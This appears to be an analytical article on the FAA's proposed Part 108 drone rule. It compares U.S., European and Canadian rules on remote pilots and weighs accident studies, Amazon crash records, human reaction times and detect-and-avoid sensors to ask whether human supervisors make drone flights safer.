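According to AVweb, the White House began reviewing the final rule on 10 July and had not finished by 3 December 2026. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gave the agency four months to publish a proposal and 16 months from publication to finish the rule, which makes it due on 7 December 2026.

The FAA missed the first of those deadlines. Its proposal was due to Congress in September 2024, and it published one almost eleven months late. An executive order of June 2025 set a faster timetable, under which DLA Piper expected a final rule around March or April 2026, but the FAA did not issue one by then. In January 2026 it had reopened the comment period on right-of-way rules and on how aircraft can be detected electronically. If the agency also misses the December deadline, the proposal will not lapse, and companies will keep applying for permission one flight or one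 route at a time.

Those applications can be very specific. In November 2026, AVweb's *FAA Approves Long-Range Drone Flight to Offshore Oil Platform* reported that the agency had authorised Skyways, a Texas drone developer, to fly its autonomous aircraft from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform in the Gulf of Mexico. The drone will inspect a pipeline route and make a simulated delivery. The FAA called it the first BVLOS authorisation for a drone leaving the American coast to cross the Gulf, and granted it under a section of the 2024 act that lets some operators skip the slower exemption process. Skyways still had to show that the flight would be safe. Part 108 is supposed to replace roughly this kind of case-by-case approval.

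The final text may differ from the proposal on any of the points above. The agency cannot disclose changes during the review, but it has revised a proposal after public comment before. It proposed that drones report their identity over the internet as well as by radio, then dropped the internet requirement after the comments came in. DLA Piper put the number of comments on Part 108 at over 3,000 when the period closed in October 2025, but the government's online docket later showed 1,025,014. Organised campaigns probably account for much of the difference by sending many copies of the same letters, so the larger number does not show how many people hold a considered view on manual control.

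### Europe, Canada and the international standards

Furchtgott-Roth observed that every country they had looked at that allows flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) seemed to allow piloted ones, and the rules in Europe and Canada support this.

The European Union's drone regulation, 2019/947, also separates automated from autonomous flight by whether a person can intervene. It defines a remote pilot as somebody who works the controls by hand or who monitors an automatic flight and can change its course at any time. According to guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, losing the control link does not make a flight autonomous.

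The regulation sorts flights by risk. The "open" category covers low-risk flights within sight by drones under 25 kilograms. These flights need no advance permission and can be automatic but not autonomous. Most commercial BVLOS work falls into the "specific" category, where the company usually assesses the risks and a national authority approves the operation. This category allows autonomous flight. The company must name a remote pilot for each flight or, if the flight is autonomous, assign each of the pilot's duties to someone else. The "certified" category covers the most dangerous flights, such as those carrying people, and can require a licensed remote pilot.

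European regulators therefore let companies apply to fly without a pilot, but they do not treat pilotless flight as the default, and they do not ban manual control. As a result, someone has to review many of these operations one by one, which is also what American companies complain about with waivers.

Canada still requires a certified pilot and has made the training harder. Since 4 November 2025, companies there have been able to make lower-risk BVLOS flights, mainly over thinly populated land, without applying for special permission each time. The pilot needs a new certificate for complex operations, which takes at least 20 hours of ground school, a written exam and a flight review with an examiner, and the company needs its own certificate. This combines the practical test that ALPA once asked the FAA for with the company responsibility that the FAA prefers. The rule is only a year old,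 so it is too early to say whether the combination is safer.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards for air travel, has had standards for a remote pilot licence since November 2022. They are in the same annex as the standards for airline pilots. Applicants must be at least 18, pass a medical examination and show that they can do the job. ICAO wrote the standards for large drones that cross borders and share airspace with airliners, and leaves each country free to decide who may fly a small drone within its borders.

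Under Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, an aircraft without a pilot may fly over another country only with that country's special permission. If the U.S. proposal became law, a Detroit company could use uncertified flight coordinators to deliver parcels in its own suburbs. To deliver across the river in Windsor, Ontario, it would need Canada's permission and certified pilots.

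## What accident records show about human and machine error

The United States, the European Union and Canada have made different choices about who must be in charge of a drone. One way to judge those choices would be to find out whether pilots prevent more accidents than they cause. Accident records cover only half of that comparison, because they include the pilot who misjudges the distance to a tree but usually not the one who notices the tree in time.

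A few incident reports do describe pilots who helped prevent an accident. *An Examination of UAS Incidents*, a study of reports that commercial pilots sent to NASA's voluntary reporting system, includes a flight near a busy airport where a Cessna passed within 100 feet of a drone. Someone warned the drone's pilot, who descended at once. The researchers still listed complacency and inadequate training among the causes, so the incident added to the count of human error even though the pilot reacted promptly.

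### Sorting accidents by cause

Airlines trace most of their accidents to human factors, meaning people's mistakes and the conditions that lead to them, and people in aviation long assumed the same was true of drones. Wild, Murray and Baxter (2016) disputed this in *Exploring Civil Drone Accidents and Incidents to Help Prevent Potential Air Disasters*. They found that equipment problems accounted for 64% of 152 civil drone accidents and lesser incidents from 2006 to 2015, whereas human factors accounted for 75% of airline cases over roughly the same decade. Just under a third of the drone cases involved a lost link.

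Wild and his co-authors warned against concluding that drone pilots make few mistakes. Large airliners have triple backups, so equipment failure seldom brings one down, and human error causes most of the remaining accidents. Drones had no comparable backups. The researchers collected every public case they could find and argued that their sample was as good as a random one because its ratio of accidents to incidents matched the airlines'. This argument is weak because two samples can share that ratio and differ in other ways. Their data also end before Part 107 took effect, so they cover an earlier generation of drones and pilots.

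Newer studies still find that machines cause more accidents than people do, but they disagree about how many more. Murray, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences*, read 290 Australian reports and found that human factors were a leading cause in 34.5%. El Safany and Bromfield (2025), in *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*, studied 60 British accidents in which a drone left its intended path and attributed 34% to faulty manufacturing and 6% to operator error. Çoban (2025), in *Examination of Human Factors in Civilian Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Accidents*, reviewed 85 British accidents and attributed 35% to human factors, with 22% due to the crew's actions and 13% to the people themselves.

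| Civil sample | Period | Technical causes | Human causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 events, several countries | 2006–2015 | 64% | At most 36% |
| 290 Australian reports | 2008–2019 | Most | 34.5% |
| 60 British loss-of-control accidents | 2015–2021 | About 70% | 6% |
| 85 British accidents | 2015–2025 | 39% | 35% |

People who blame pilots for most drone accidents usually cite military data. In July 2026 the trade site DRONELIFE repeated a finding that human factors contributed to 60.2% of 221 military accidents, and concluded that the aircraft had never been the weakest link. That figure comes from a 2006 paper by Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable. Wild, Murray and Baxter point out that two other military reviews put the human share lower, at 34% and 17%.

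### Why the shares differ

The two British studies used accident reports from the same country and overlapping years, yet one found 6% and the other 35%. Most of that gap must come from how the researchers counted. El Safany and Bromfield treated the first thing that went wrong as the cause. If a motor failed and the pilot then pressed the wrong button, they counted the motor failure as the cause and the pilot's mistake as a contributing factor. Operator error made up 14% of their contributing factors. Çoban sorted everything that contributed to an accident into themes, which gives the pilot's mistake more weight.

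Some categories also cover more than their names suggest. Of the 100 Australian reports with a human cause, nine concerned wind and 15 concerned bird strikes, because the classification scheme the researchers used includes the physical environment among the conditions behind human error. Without these 24 reports, the human share falls from 34.5% to about 26%. Technical failures can also involve human mistakes. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, found a rise in equipment failures that operators could have avoided through better pre-flight checks and battery care. A battery failure caused by poor care could be classed as either human or technical.

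The military studies also cover different aircraft, which are often large and fly far from their crews, while most of the British drones weighed less than ten kilograms. Far more people fly drones for fun than for work, but private flights made up only 3% of the British loss-of-control sample, so these studies mostly describe professionals. Hobbyists probably account for most of the American data on drones near airports.

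Most mishaps never reach a database. A New Zealand study that Murray and colleagues cite found that operators did not report more than 85% of drone incidents from 2015 to 2022, most often because they did not think them serious. Investigators examined only ten of the 290 Australian cases, and the rest were the pilots' own accounts. Pilots have a reason to report a faulty compass more readily than their own inattention. Relying on pilots' accounts may also explain why none of the Australian cases were attributed to bad management, since a pilot may not know what the company did wrong, or may own the company.

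Investigators can make the opposite mistake and blame the last person involved. In February 2025 Amazon was testing in Oregon whether its delivery drone could land safely when something got in its way. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone overhead. The delivery drone descended to avoid the other one, hit the cart, reached the ground, took off again without a command and crashed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, attributed the crash to the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, but the findings in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) include the code "Aircraft control - Pilot". The narrative describes no mistake by the pilot, who had a commercial certificate and about 800 hours of flying. A researcher who sorted accidents by these codes would count this one as pilot error.

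### How often a pilot saves the flight

Professional pilots who want to keep manual controls say they need them to rescue a failing drone. The best available figures on such rescues come from the British sample of 60 loss-of-control accidents, in which only three drones recovered. In 35 of the accidents, pilots did not attempt a recovery because they had too little time, had lost sight of the drone or did not realise that anything was wrong. In the rest, they mostly switched to manual control or pressed the return-to-home button or kill switch.

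Accident records are a poor source of evidence on successful rescues, because a pilot who takes over, steadies the drone and lands it has no accident to report. The three recoveries out of 60 are therefore weak evidence against hand-flying. They show that pilots sometimes fail, but not whether pilots save one failing drone in twenty or nineteen in twenty. Some of the drones in the records were also impossible to save. El Safany and Bromfield note that neither a pilot nor software can recover a drone that has lost all power.

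Their figures on experience are more useful. The median pilot had 38 hours of flying in total and only 10.5 on the model that crashed, and 62% of the accidents happened to pilots with fewer than 20 hours on that model. El Safany and Bromfield sensibly recommend a minimum number of supervised hours, although nobody knows what share of all British drone flights such beginners make. If they make 62% of the flights, their accident rate is no worse than anyone else's. A survey of commercial pilots, *Working under the Shadow of Drones* (2023), also linked technical training to a lower risk of mishaps. Pilots who choose to train may be more careful to begin with, so this is modest evidence for practical training and no evidence for the written test.

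### Collisions with other aircraft

On the evening of 21 September 2017 a small DJI drone hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter off Staten Island, New York. Its owner was flying it for fun and had deliberately sent it about two and a half miles away, out of his sight. He learned of the collision only when investigators contacted him. The helicopter landed safely with a damaged rotor blade. The NTSB blamed the owner's decision to fly out of sight and named his incomplete knowledge of the rules as a contributing factor.

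In January 2025, a drone damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles after flying out of its pilot's sight. He had launched it from a car park in Santa Monica to look at the wildfires and sent it more than a mile and a half away. The plane landed safely with a hole in its wing. The drone pilot's lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofence.

Both men were hobbyists, so neither accident is evidence against commercial pilots. The knowledge test covers the rules they broke, but passing it probably wouldn't have stopped someone who flew his drone out of sight on purpose. A geofence with up-to-date temporary restrictions would probably have prevented both collisions. No supervisor was watching either flight, and one who could see the drone's position on a map might have called it back.

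Certified pilots also hit other aircraft. One flew into another aircraft while both were covering a race. The NTSB found that neither the organisers nor the pilot seemed to appreciate the risk, and suggested separate operating areas, observers or agreed points for breaking off. In a 2018 collision between a drone and a hot-air balloon, the NTSB blamed the drone pilot for flying close to another aircraft without arranging it beforehand and without the necessary skill. The pilot had carried on even though the drone's app repeatedly indicated that automatic tracking was failing and that obstacle avoidance had activated. Software that broke off the flight at the first such warning would have prevented the collision, though a better-trained pilot might not have started the flight at all.

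### Mistakes before takeoff

When software steers a drone, people still enter the data it uses. Murray and colleagues describe a case in which somebody planning a flight from a beach in New South Wales selected coordinates in the northern hemisphere. After losing its link, the drone set off for the wrong place and did not return.

A crew of five could not prevent a similar accident in West Virginia in March 2026. Pyka, which makes autonomous cargo aircraft, was testing its Pelican Cargo with a pilot in command, a remote pilot, two observers and someone at the ground station. The aircraft flew itself, though the crew could take manual control. It hit a tree while descending to land, then a power line. According to *Summit Point, WV* (2026), from NTSB Reports, an independent website that republishes the board's findings, staff had measured the trees near the runway as 46 feet tall. They had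 measured from the height of the runway, but the software added the 46 feet to the height of the lower ground where the trees stood. If that ground was 14 feet below the runway, for instance, the software would place the treetops 14 feet too low. The staff had also missed a tree about 15 feet taller than the rest.

The crew flew several passes to check the approach before the pilot chose to land, so the flight had ample human oversight. The NTSB identified an incorrect obstacle height as the probable cause and added that laser sensors could have detected the tree and aborted the landing automatically. In this case, such sensors would have been a better safeguard than adding a sixth person.

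The Orlando drone show began with mistakes of the same kind. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) summarises the NTSB's final report, published on 15 September 2026. The crew had placed the show 59 feet out of position, closer to the audience, and the pilot had not updated the geofence. The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows, continued this one after losing control of 43 drones. One drone hit a seven-year-old boy at about 45 miles per hour, less than a minute after taking off, and he needed open-heart surgery.

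That drone flew so briefly that a command to stop the show might have come too late for the boy, but a check before takeoff would have come in time. The pilot later said that another five or ten minutes with the checklist might have made the difference. Sky Elements, the company that ran the show, now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists and locked flight settings. Software could do part of this more reliably by blocking the launch when the geofence does not match the show's position, but a person still has to enter the audience's location.

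Adding a person can also create a new way to fail. In a British accident near Coventry Hospital, a drone had a remote pilot and a backup pilot with a hand controller. The hand controller was still set to "disarm" when the drone took off. When the drone came within its range, the motors stopped and the drone fell into a wooded area. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) blamed this mismatch together with a software bug. The crash required both the presence of the backup pilot and software that would obey an order to stop the motors in mid-air.

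### Amazon's crashes

Amazon has the best-documented accident record of any drone delivery company, partly because its drones have hit objects in public places. None of the accidents below injured anyone.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Pendleton, Oregon | Two drones collided during a test of engine failures |
| December 2024 | Pendleton, Oregon | Two drones shut off their motors in the air |
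| February 2025 | Pendleton, Oregon | A drone hit a cart during a landing test |
| October 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit the same crane |
| November 2025 | Waco, Texas | A drone clipped an internet cable after a delivery |
| February 2026 | Richardson, Texas | A drone hit an apartment building |
| November 2026 | Huntington Woods, Michigan | A drone hit a cable and crashed onto a garage |

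The December 2024 crashes of two Amazon drones were machine failures. *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star, describes a drone returning from a practice delivery and cutting power to all six propellers 217 feet up. Four minutes later another did the same at 183 feet. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding that a recent software update had produced a wrong altitude reading.

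Bloomberg said that rain had interfered with the sensors, but the NTSB recorded no rain in the area, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Amazon had also removed the squat switches, which physically detect whether a drone is on the ground. With those in place, one wrong altitude reading might not have stopped the motors.

An object dropped from 217 feet lands in about four seconds, so a pilot could hardly have saved the first drone. Four minutes was enough for a supervisor to suspect the second, but an order to land would probably have brought on the same failure. Better software testing and a backup sensor were the real remedies, and a test range was the right place to discover that. (Amazon also paused its commercial flights from January to April 2025, because it was worried that desert dust was confusing the altitude sensors.)

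People had more chances to prevent the crane collisions. Amazon's staff check the area around the Tolleson depot from a rooftop twice a day. On 1 October 2025 they checked at about 6:58 a.m. and saw no obstacles, according to NTSB Reports' *Tolleson, AZ* (2025). Between 7:30 and 8:00 a construction crew raised a crane about 1.25 miles from the depot. It reached an estimated 197 feet, and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet. The first drone hit it at 9:49. The second did not take off until 9:56 and hit the crane about two minutes later, according to Adam Report (2025), a blog that reprints the board's narratives.

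Amazon had seven minutes to keep the second drone on the ground. Software could have kept it there as easily as a person, by blocking launches along a route where a drone had just disappeared. The FAA already requires Amazon's pilots to hold a certificate, and that made no difference. It is unclear why the pilots did not stop the launch.

According to DroneDJ, Amazon told CNN it was confident there "wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology" and that it would look out for cranes more carefully. That is correct only if the technology is not supposed to detect cranes. A researcher could classify this accident as environmental (a crane appeared), technical (the drones did not avoid it) or human (the staff checked too early, and nobody held the second drone). In its account of how it tests its drones, Amazon describes operator mistakes as "a helpfully limited area", but here its main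 defence against new obstacles was two human inspections a day.

The two cable accidents were very similar and happened a year apart. In Waco, the drone clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden and landed itself safely. The NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. On 20 November 2026, another drone hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing after a delivery to a house near Detroit, lost a propeller and came down on the neighbour's garage. The FAA's preliminary report instead describes the drone as entangled in power lines. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that both the FAA and the NTSB are now investigating.

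The customer in Michigan told a local television station that he realised the drone was under a wire and was going to come up beneath it, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. He needed no training to foresee the problem because he could see the garden, which a pilot in a distant office could not have done without a live camera picture. Someone could have marked the wire when Amazon first approved the address, and a better sensor might have detected it. An investigation in Waco might have led to either remedy before the Michigan crash.

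### What a clean record proves

Mint reports that Amazon's drones fly nearly 6,000 times a day and have delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026. Walmart's delivery partners, Wing and Zipline, had together passed two million deliveries worldwide by November 2025, according to FLYING. These totals can't show how safe the flights are without counts of crashes and injuries. SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* (2026) account of Amazon's Richardson crash exists mainly because a resident happened to be filming.

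Suppose a company has made N flights without seriously injuring anyone. If each flight carries the same small probability p of a serious injury, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). That chance drops to 5% when pN is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after N flights without a serious injury, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/N.

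So after 48,000 clean flights, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 16,000. Amazon makes that many flights in eight days. The table shows which rates various clean records would rule out, and what the highest remaining rate would mean for a network making 130,000 flights a day, the number Zipline has sought for Arizona.

| Clean flights | Rate could still be as high as | Serious injuries at 130,000 flights a day |
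|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 1 in 16,000 | About 8 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1.3 a day |
| 2 million | 1 in 667,000 | About one every 5 days |
| 142 million | 1 in 47 million | About one a year |

These are upper limits, and the true rates are probably much lower. But Amazon aims to make 500 million deliveries a year by 2030, and at 1 in 667,000 that would mean 750 serious injuries a year. Even two million flights without a serious injury could not rule out that rate, which the public would find intolerable.

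The rule also assumes that flights are independent and that future flights will resemble past ones. Amazon's record contradicts both assumptions. Its drones failed in pairs, once because of a shared software update and once because of a shared route. A company that changes its software or moves from a Texas suburb to a Chicago one cannot simply add the new flights to the old total. The FAA's BEYOND programme has tested long-distance drone flights with state, local and tribal governments since 2020. Its flight total would support this calculation only with a complete count of injuries, and only for the kinds of flight it included.

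Crashes are more common than injuries, so their rate can be estimated sooner. Amazon's drones are known to have hit buildings twice in 2026. If they made 300,000 flights in that time, an illustrative figure, they hit a building once every 150,000 flights. With only two events, the true rate could be about three times higher, and higher still if some crashes were neither filmed nor reported.

### A comparison nobody has made

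Researchers would have to compare similar flights with and without pilots to learn whether pilots make drones safer. The studies of accident causes don't allow this comparison because they don't count safe flights. If human error causes 35% of accidents, removing the pilot might prevent those accidents, but it might also add a larger number that pilots now prevent.

Comparing delivery companies with ordinary Part 107 pilots would not work either, because a delivery drone follows a planned route above most obstacles, while a roof inspector flies a drone within a few feet of the gutter. Delivery companies also currently have certified pilots, so there is no large American fleet without them to use for comparison.

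Part 108 would create such a fleet, but its reporting rules would bias the comparison. Companies would have to report lost links and unplanned landings, while a Part 107 pilot has to report only serious injuries and damage above $500. The flights without pilots would look more dangerous simply because more of their problems would be reported to the FAA. The agency could fix this by asking a sample of Part 107 businesses to keep the same records, along with their flight hours.

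A randomized trial would give a clearer answer. One company could fly the same drones over the same neighbourhoods and randomly assign each flight to a certified pilot or a coordinator it had trained itself, with the same number of drones per person. If one group crashed once in every 100,000 flights and the other crashed half as often, the trial would need about 4.9 million flights in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take four and a half years at Amazon's present pace, or eleven weeks at 130,000 flights a day.

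Companies could start on a cheaper version now by using their flight data to simulate what each drone would have done if its supervisor had not overruled the software. The records would then include both overrides that avoided a real obstacle, such as a tree, and overrides made for an obstacle that was not there.

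## Whether a person can step in quickly enough

A trial would show whether supervisors prevent accidents overall, but simple arithmetic is enough to see that they can't help in some cases where people expect them to. To keep a drone clear of a helicopter, a person has to notice the helicopter, work out that the two are on course to collide, decide what to do and send a command. The command then has to reach the drone, and the drone has to move, while the two aircraft keep getting closer.

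### Twelve and a half seconds

The FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), a guidance circular without the force of law, has a chart for pilots of crewed aircraft that gives times for most of these steps, from seeing an object to the aircraft starting to respond. The steps in the chart add up to 12.5 seconds.

Suppose a helicopter flies at 60 metres per second (about 134 miles per hour) straight towards a delivery drone flying at 20 metres per second. The gap between them shrinks by 80 metres per second, so somebody has to notice the threat at 1,000 metres just for the drone to begin moving out of the way. The table also includes illustrative figures of one second for signals to cross the radio or mobile link and six seconds for the drone to drop 30 metres at five metres per second.

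| Step | Seconds | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| See the object | 0.1 | 8 m |
| Recognise an aircraft | 1.0 | 80 m |
| Realise it is on a collision course | 5.0 | 400 m |
| Decide which way to turn | 4.0 | 320 m |
| Move the hands | 0.4 | 32 m |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 | 160 m |
| FAA total | 12.5 | 1,000 m |
| Link delay | 1.0 | 80 m |
| Drop 30 metres | 6.0 | 480 m |
| Total | 19.5 | 1,560 m |

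With these additions, the supervisor has to notice the helicopter almost a mile away.

The 12.5 seconds is a rough number. In the 2016 edition of *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance*, the FAA called it the average person's reaction time and warned that it mattered particularly with small drones. But nine of those seconds are thinking time, spent recognising the collision course and choosing a direction. The 2022 edition traces the figures to the US Naval Aviation Safety Center, by way of a Canadian accident report. They describe typical pilots in a cockpit, so they are only a guide to how quickly someone supervising drones from a desk would react.

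Such a supervisor could well be faster. A screen that draws both paths and sounds an alarm would make a collision course much easier to recognise, and a small drone probably responds sooner than an aeroplane. But a supervisor who needed only half the FAA's time would still have to start more than 1,000 metres away, because the link delay and the descent would take just as long.

### Who can see whom

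A surveyor standing below the drone during a roof inspection is fairly well placed to step in. Seen head-on, a helicopter's body is roughly 2.5 metres wide, so at 1,000 metres it looks about a quarter as wide as the full moon. A surveyor looking the right way should see it on a clear day, and will probably hear the rotors too. Because the drone is almost stationary, the helicopter approaches it at 60 metres per second instead of 80. The surveyor can lower the drone towards the roof, which will usually be enough to avoid a collision.

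The helicopter pilot has a much harder task. At 1,000 metres, a drone 35 centimetres across is close to the smallest thing normal eyesight can make out. At 200 metres it is easier to see, but in the example above the pilot would then have two and a half seconds left. An aircraft on a collision course also hardly moves across the windscreen. The FAA warns in its circular that a smear or dirty spot can hide it until it suddenly seems to grow.

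In 2017 Embry-Riddle modelled how likely pilots flying near airports at 60 to 160 knots were to see a small drone. The chance was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those hobbyists fly (quoted in AOPA, 2025). These are modelled probabilities, but the geometry also suggests that small drones are hard to see.

A supervisor ten miles away can't see either aircraft, so reaction time matters only once equipment has detected the helicopter. If the helicopter broadcasts its position by ADS-B, the supervisor usually has enough time to step in. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, includes one drone company's statement that its drones detect broadcasting aircraft a few miles away. At three miles, the supervisor in the example has 60 seconds, about three times as long as the whole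 sequence takes. If the helicopter does not broadcast and the drone has no other sensor, nothing appears on the supervisor's screen, so neither training nor a joystick would help.

### Hours with nothing to do

A minute is enough for someone who is paying attention, but a person supervising reliable software has little to do for most of a shift. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Langelier, the Navy speaker at the National Academies workshop, treated this weakness as a reason to give repetitive tasks to software and unusual ones to people.

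In 2013, Mary Cummings and colleagues published an experiment much closer to drone supervision, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Thirty people each supervised a simulated group of unmanned vehicles for four hours. The software needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and on average they were distracted for almost half the time. The second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the session but checked back often enough to help when the software needed it.

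That result is encouraging for supervisors whose decisions can wait. Someone who glances at a screen every 30 seconds will catch a conflict that appears 60 seconds ahead with at least 30 seconds left, but one that appears 20 seconds ahead may be over before the next glance.

An alarm would call the supervisor back to the screen, but people may then stop looking for problems the alarm misses. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this over-trust in 1993 with 40 people and a simple flight simulator. Software monitored the engine gauges while the participants steered and managed fuel. When the software's reliability stayed constant, participants caught only about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes, they caught about four-fifths.

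In a second experiment, the participants only had to monitor, and they did well. So a supervisor whose only job is to watch might avoid the problem. But delivery companies have a reason to fill quiet hours with messages and paperwork, and good software would be wrong so rarely that supervisors would get little practice at doubting it.

Hand-flying skill seems to last better than attention. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation removed. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

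This finding weakens the argument that automation makes pilots forget how to steer, but only for people who had learned thoroughly. Most pilots in the British loss-of-control accidents had little practice on the model that crashed. The finding also suggests that refresher training for drone supervisors should include practice in working out what has gone wrong, as well as manual flying for those who have manual controls.

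None of these researchers studied commercial drone supervisors at work. Their experiments are good evidence that attention drifts and trust grows, but poor evidence of how often a delivery company's staff would miss an alert.

### When there are minutes to spare

People are most useful when a problem develops slowly or when the important information is not in the drone's data. Weather is the clearest case. If a line of storms will reach a delivery area in 20 minutes, a supervisor can stop new launches and bring back the drones already flying. Software with a good forecast could do the same, and it should when the decision depends only on a simple wind limit. A person is more useful when the forecast, the sensors and a phone call from the launch site conflict.

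News of emergencies on the ground also reaches people first. If a car crash closes a road under a delivery route and the police tell the company that a medical helicopter will land there in five minutes, the supervisor can close the route before the helicopter comes within range of any drone's receiver. The supervisor doesn't need to see or steer the drones, but somebody has to answer the phone and have a quick way to close a piece of airspace to the whole fleet.

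Simple predictions of where other aircraft will go are sometimes wrong. A crop-spraying plane, for example, flies along a field, pulls up, turns round and comes back a few yards over. Software that extends the plane's present heading will predict that it is leaving, but someone who knows the work will expect it back in under a minute. A police helicopter circling a neighbourhood presents the same problem. Designers can program software to recognise these patterns once they know about them, and until then a supervisor can keep the drones out of the area.

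A supervisor may also notice that the data is wrong. ADS-B relies on satellite positioning, which an attacker can jam or falsify. The GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA had no defined system for detecting all such threats in real time. If six aircraft on the screen suddenly jump to the same spot, a person may suspect interference and ground the fleet. A subtler error, such as one helicopter shown half a mile from its true position, would probably fool both the person and the software.

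In the crane accident in Arizona, Amazon had seven minutes between the first collision and the launch of the second drone, more than 30 times the FAA's 12.5 seconds. Slow reactions therefore cannot explain the second collision.

### Letting the drone watch for aircraft

Detect-and-avoid systems can automate the urgent steps, but much of the available equipment only detects other aircraft and shows them to the operator, who then has to move the drone. Some drones also have software that uses the sensor's data to steer clear without waiting for a command.

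By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight. GAO found that most of them relied on ADS-B receivers, which pick up an aircraft's position, height and speed at least once a second. But many aircraft that fly low don't have to broadcast. The federal requirement covers the airspace around the busiest airports and most airspace above 10,000 feet, but not much of the low airspace elsewhere. Crop-spraying planes and some helicopters can work entirely outside the covered areas. Balloons and gliders often have no electrical system to power the equipment, and the FAA lets aircraft on sensitive police or military missions switch it off.

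To find those aircraft, a drone company needs another kind of sensor, and each has weaknesses.

| Equipment | What it can find | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | Aircraft that broadcast, from miles away | Misses all others; hills block the signal |
| Cameras | Aircraft in view, broadcasting or not | Can mistake birds for aircraft; cloud gets in the way |
| Microphones | Aircraft they can hear, and the rough direction | Wind and road noise; work best in quiet places |
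| Ground radar | Aircraft in range, day or night | Short range; hard to move |

Pilots' groups told GAO that the safest drones would combine a receiver with one of the other three. Drone companies answered that extra sensors add weight, and that a heavier drone does more damage if it hits an aircraft. That is true, but a few extra ounces of camera seem justified if they prevent many collisions. Neither side gave GAO numbers that would settle the disagreement.

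Short-range sensors are of little use if a person has to respond to them. If a camera detects the helicopter at 800 metres, the collision is ten seconds away. A supervisor working at the pace of the FAA's chart would still be deciding which way to turn when the two collided. Software that reacted in one second and then lowered the drone for six would finish with three seconds to spare.

One compromise would be for software to propose a manoeuvre and a person to approve it. The person could stop the drone from dodging birds unnecessarily, but waiting for approval would use up the seconds that the software saved. Unnecessary dodges also usually do little harm when nobody is on board. However, the Amazon drone that hit a cart in Oregon had descended to avoid another drone, so the software also has to account for what is underneath.

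The Part 108 proposal would require drones to detect and avoid broadcasting aircraft automatically wherever they fly. They would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports; Class C airspace, which surrounds other busy airports with a control tower and radar service; and Category 5 areas, where the most people live. The FAA chose Class B and C because low-flying crewed aircraft are most concentrated near those airports.

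AOPA welcomed the requirement in Class B and C airspace but asked why it stopped there. Aircraft in that airspace already have to broadcast, so a drone will seldom meet one that doesn't. The exceptions are mostly aircraft with failed equipment or special permission. Spraying planes, ultralights and seaplanes fly over farmland, where they don't have to broadcast. AOPA is right to question the limit, because the FAA's choice puts the second sensor mainly where the first already works best. CSIS recommends requiring independent detection wherever a drone has a meaningful chance of meeting an aircraft that does not broadcast, which follows the risk much more closely.

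### Who gives way

Under Part 107 a drone gives way to every other aircraft. Between crewed aircraft, the one less able to turn generally has right of way, so an aeroplane gives way to a balloon.

The Part 108 proposal would reverse who has the right of way in much of the country. According to the FAA's January notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position, flying in Class B or C airspace, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or flying over a Category 5 area. To keep the right of way elsewhere, the crewed aircraft's pilot could use ADS-B or a cheaper, portable transmitter that the FAA has yet to approve. The industry calls being detectable in this way electronic conspicuity.

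Drones would also have complete right of way in "shielded areas", strips close to structures such as power lines. According to NAAA, the crop-spraying association, the exceptions for aircraft that broadcast their position and for aircraft using airports would not apply there. Its members often fly right beside such lines.

Suppose a spraying plane without a transmitter is working a field when a survey drone crosses the field. The drone would have the right of way and would not need a sensor that could find the plane. The plane's pilot would have to give way to a drone he probably could not see. If neither can detect the other, the right of way only helps decide who was at fault after they collide.

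Most objections from crewed aviation start from this problem. In a response written with groups representing firefighting, medical, agricultural, balloon and parachute pilots, AOPA argued that many drones can stop and hover, so they should be the ones to move. The Experimental Aircraft Association added that a balloon may be unable to avoid a drone even with plenty of warning, according to General Aviation News (2025). AOPA would allow narrow exceptions, such as a drone hovering close to the ground to inspect something.

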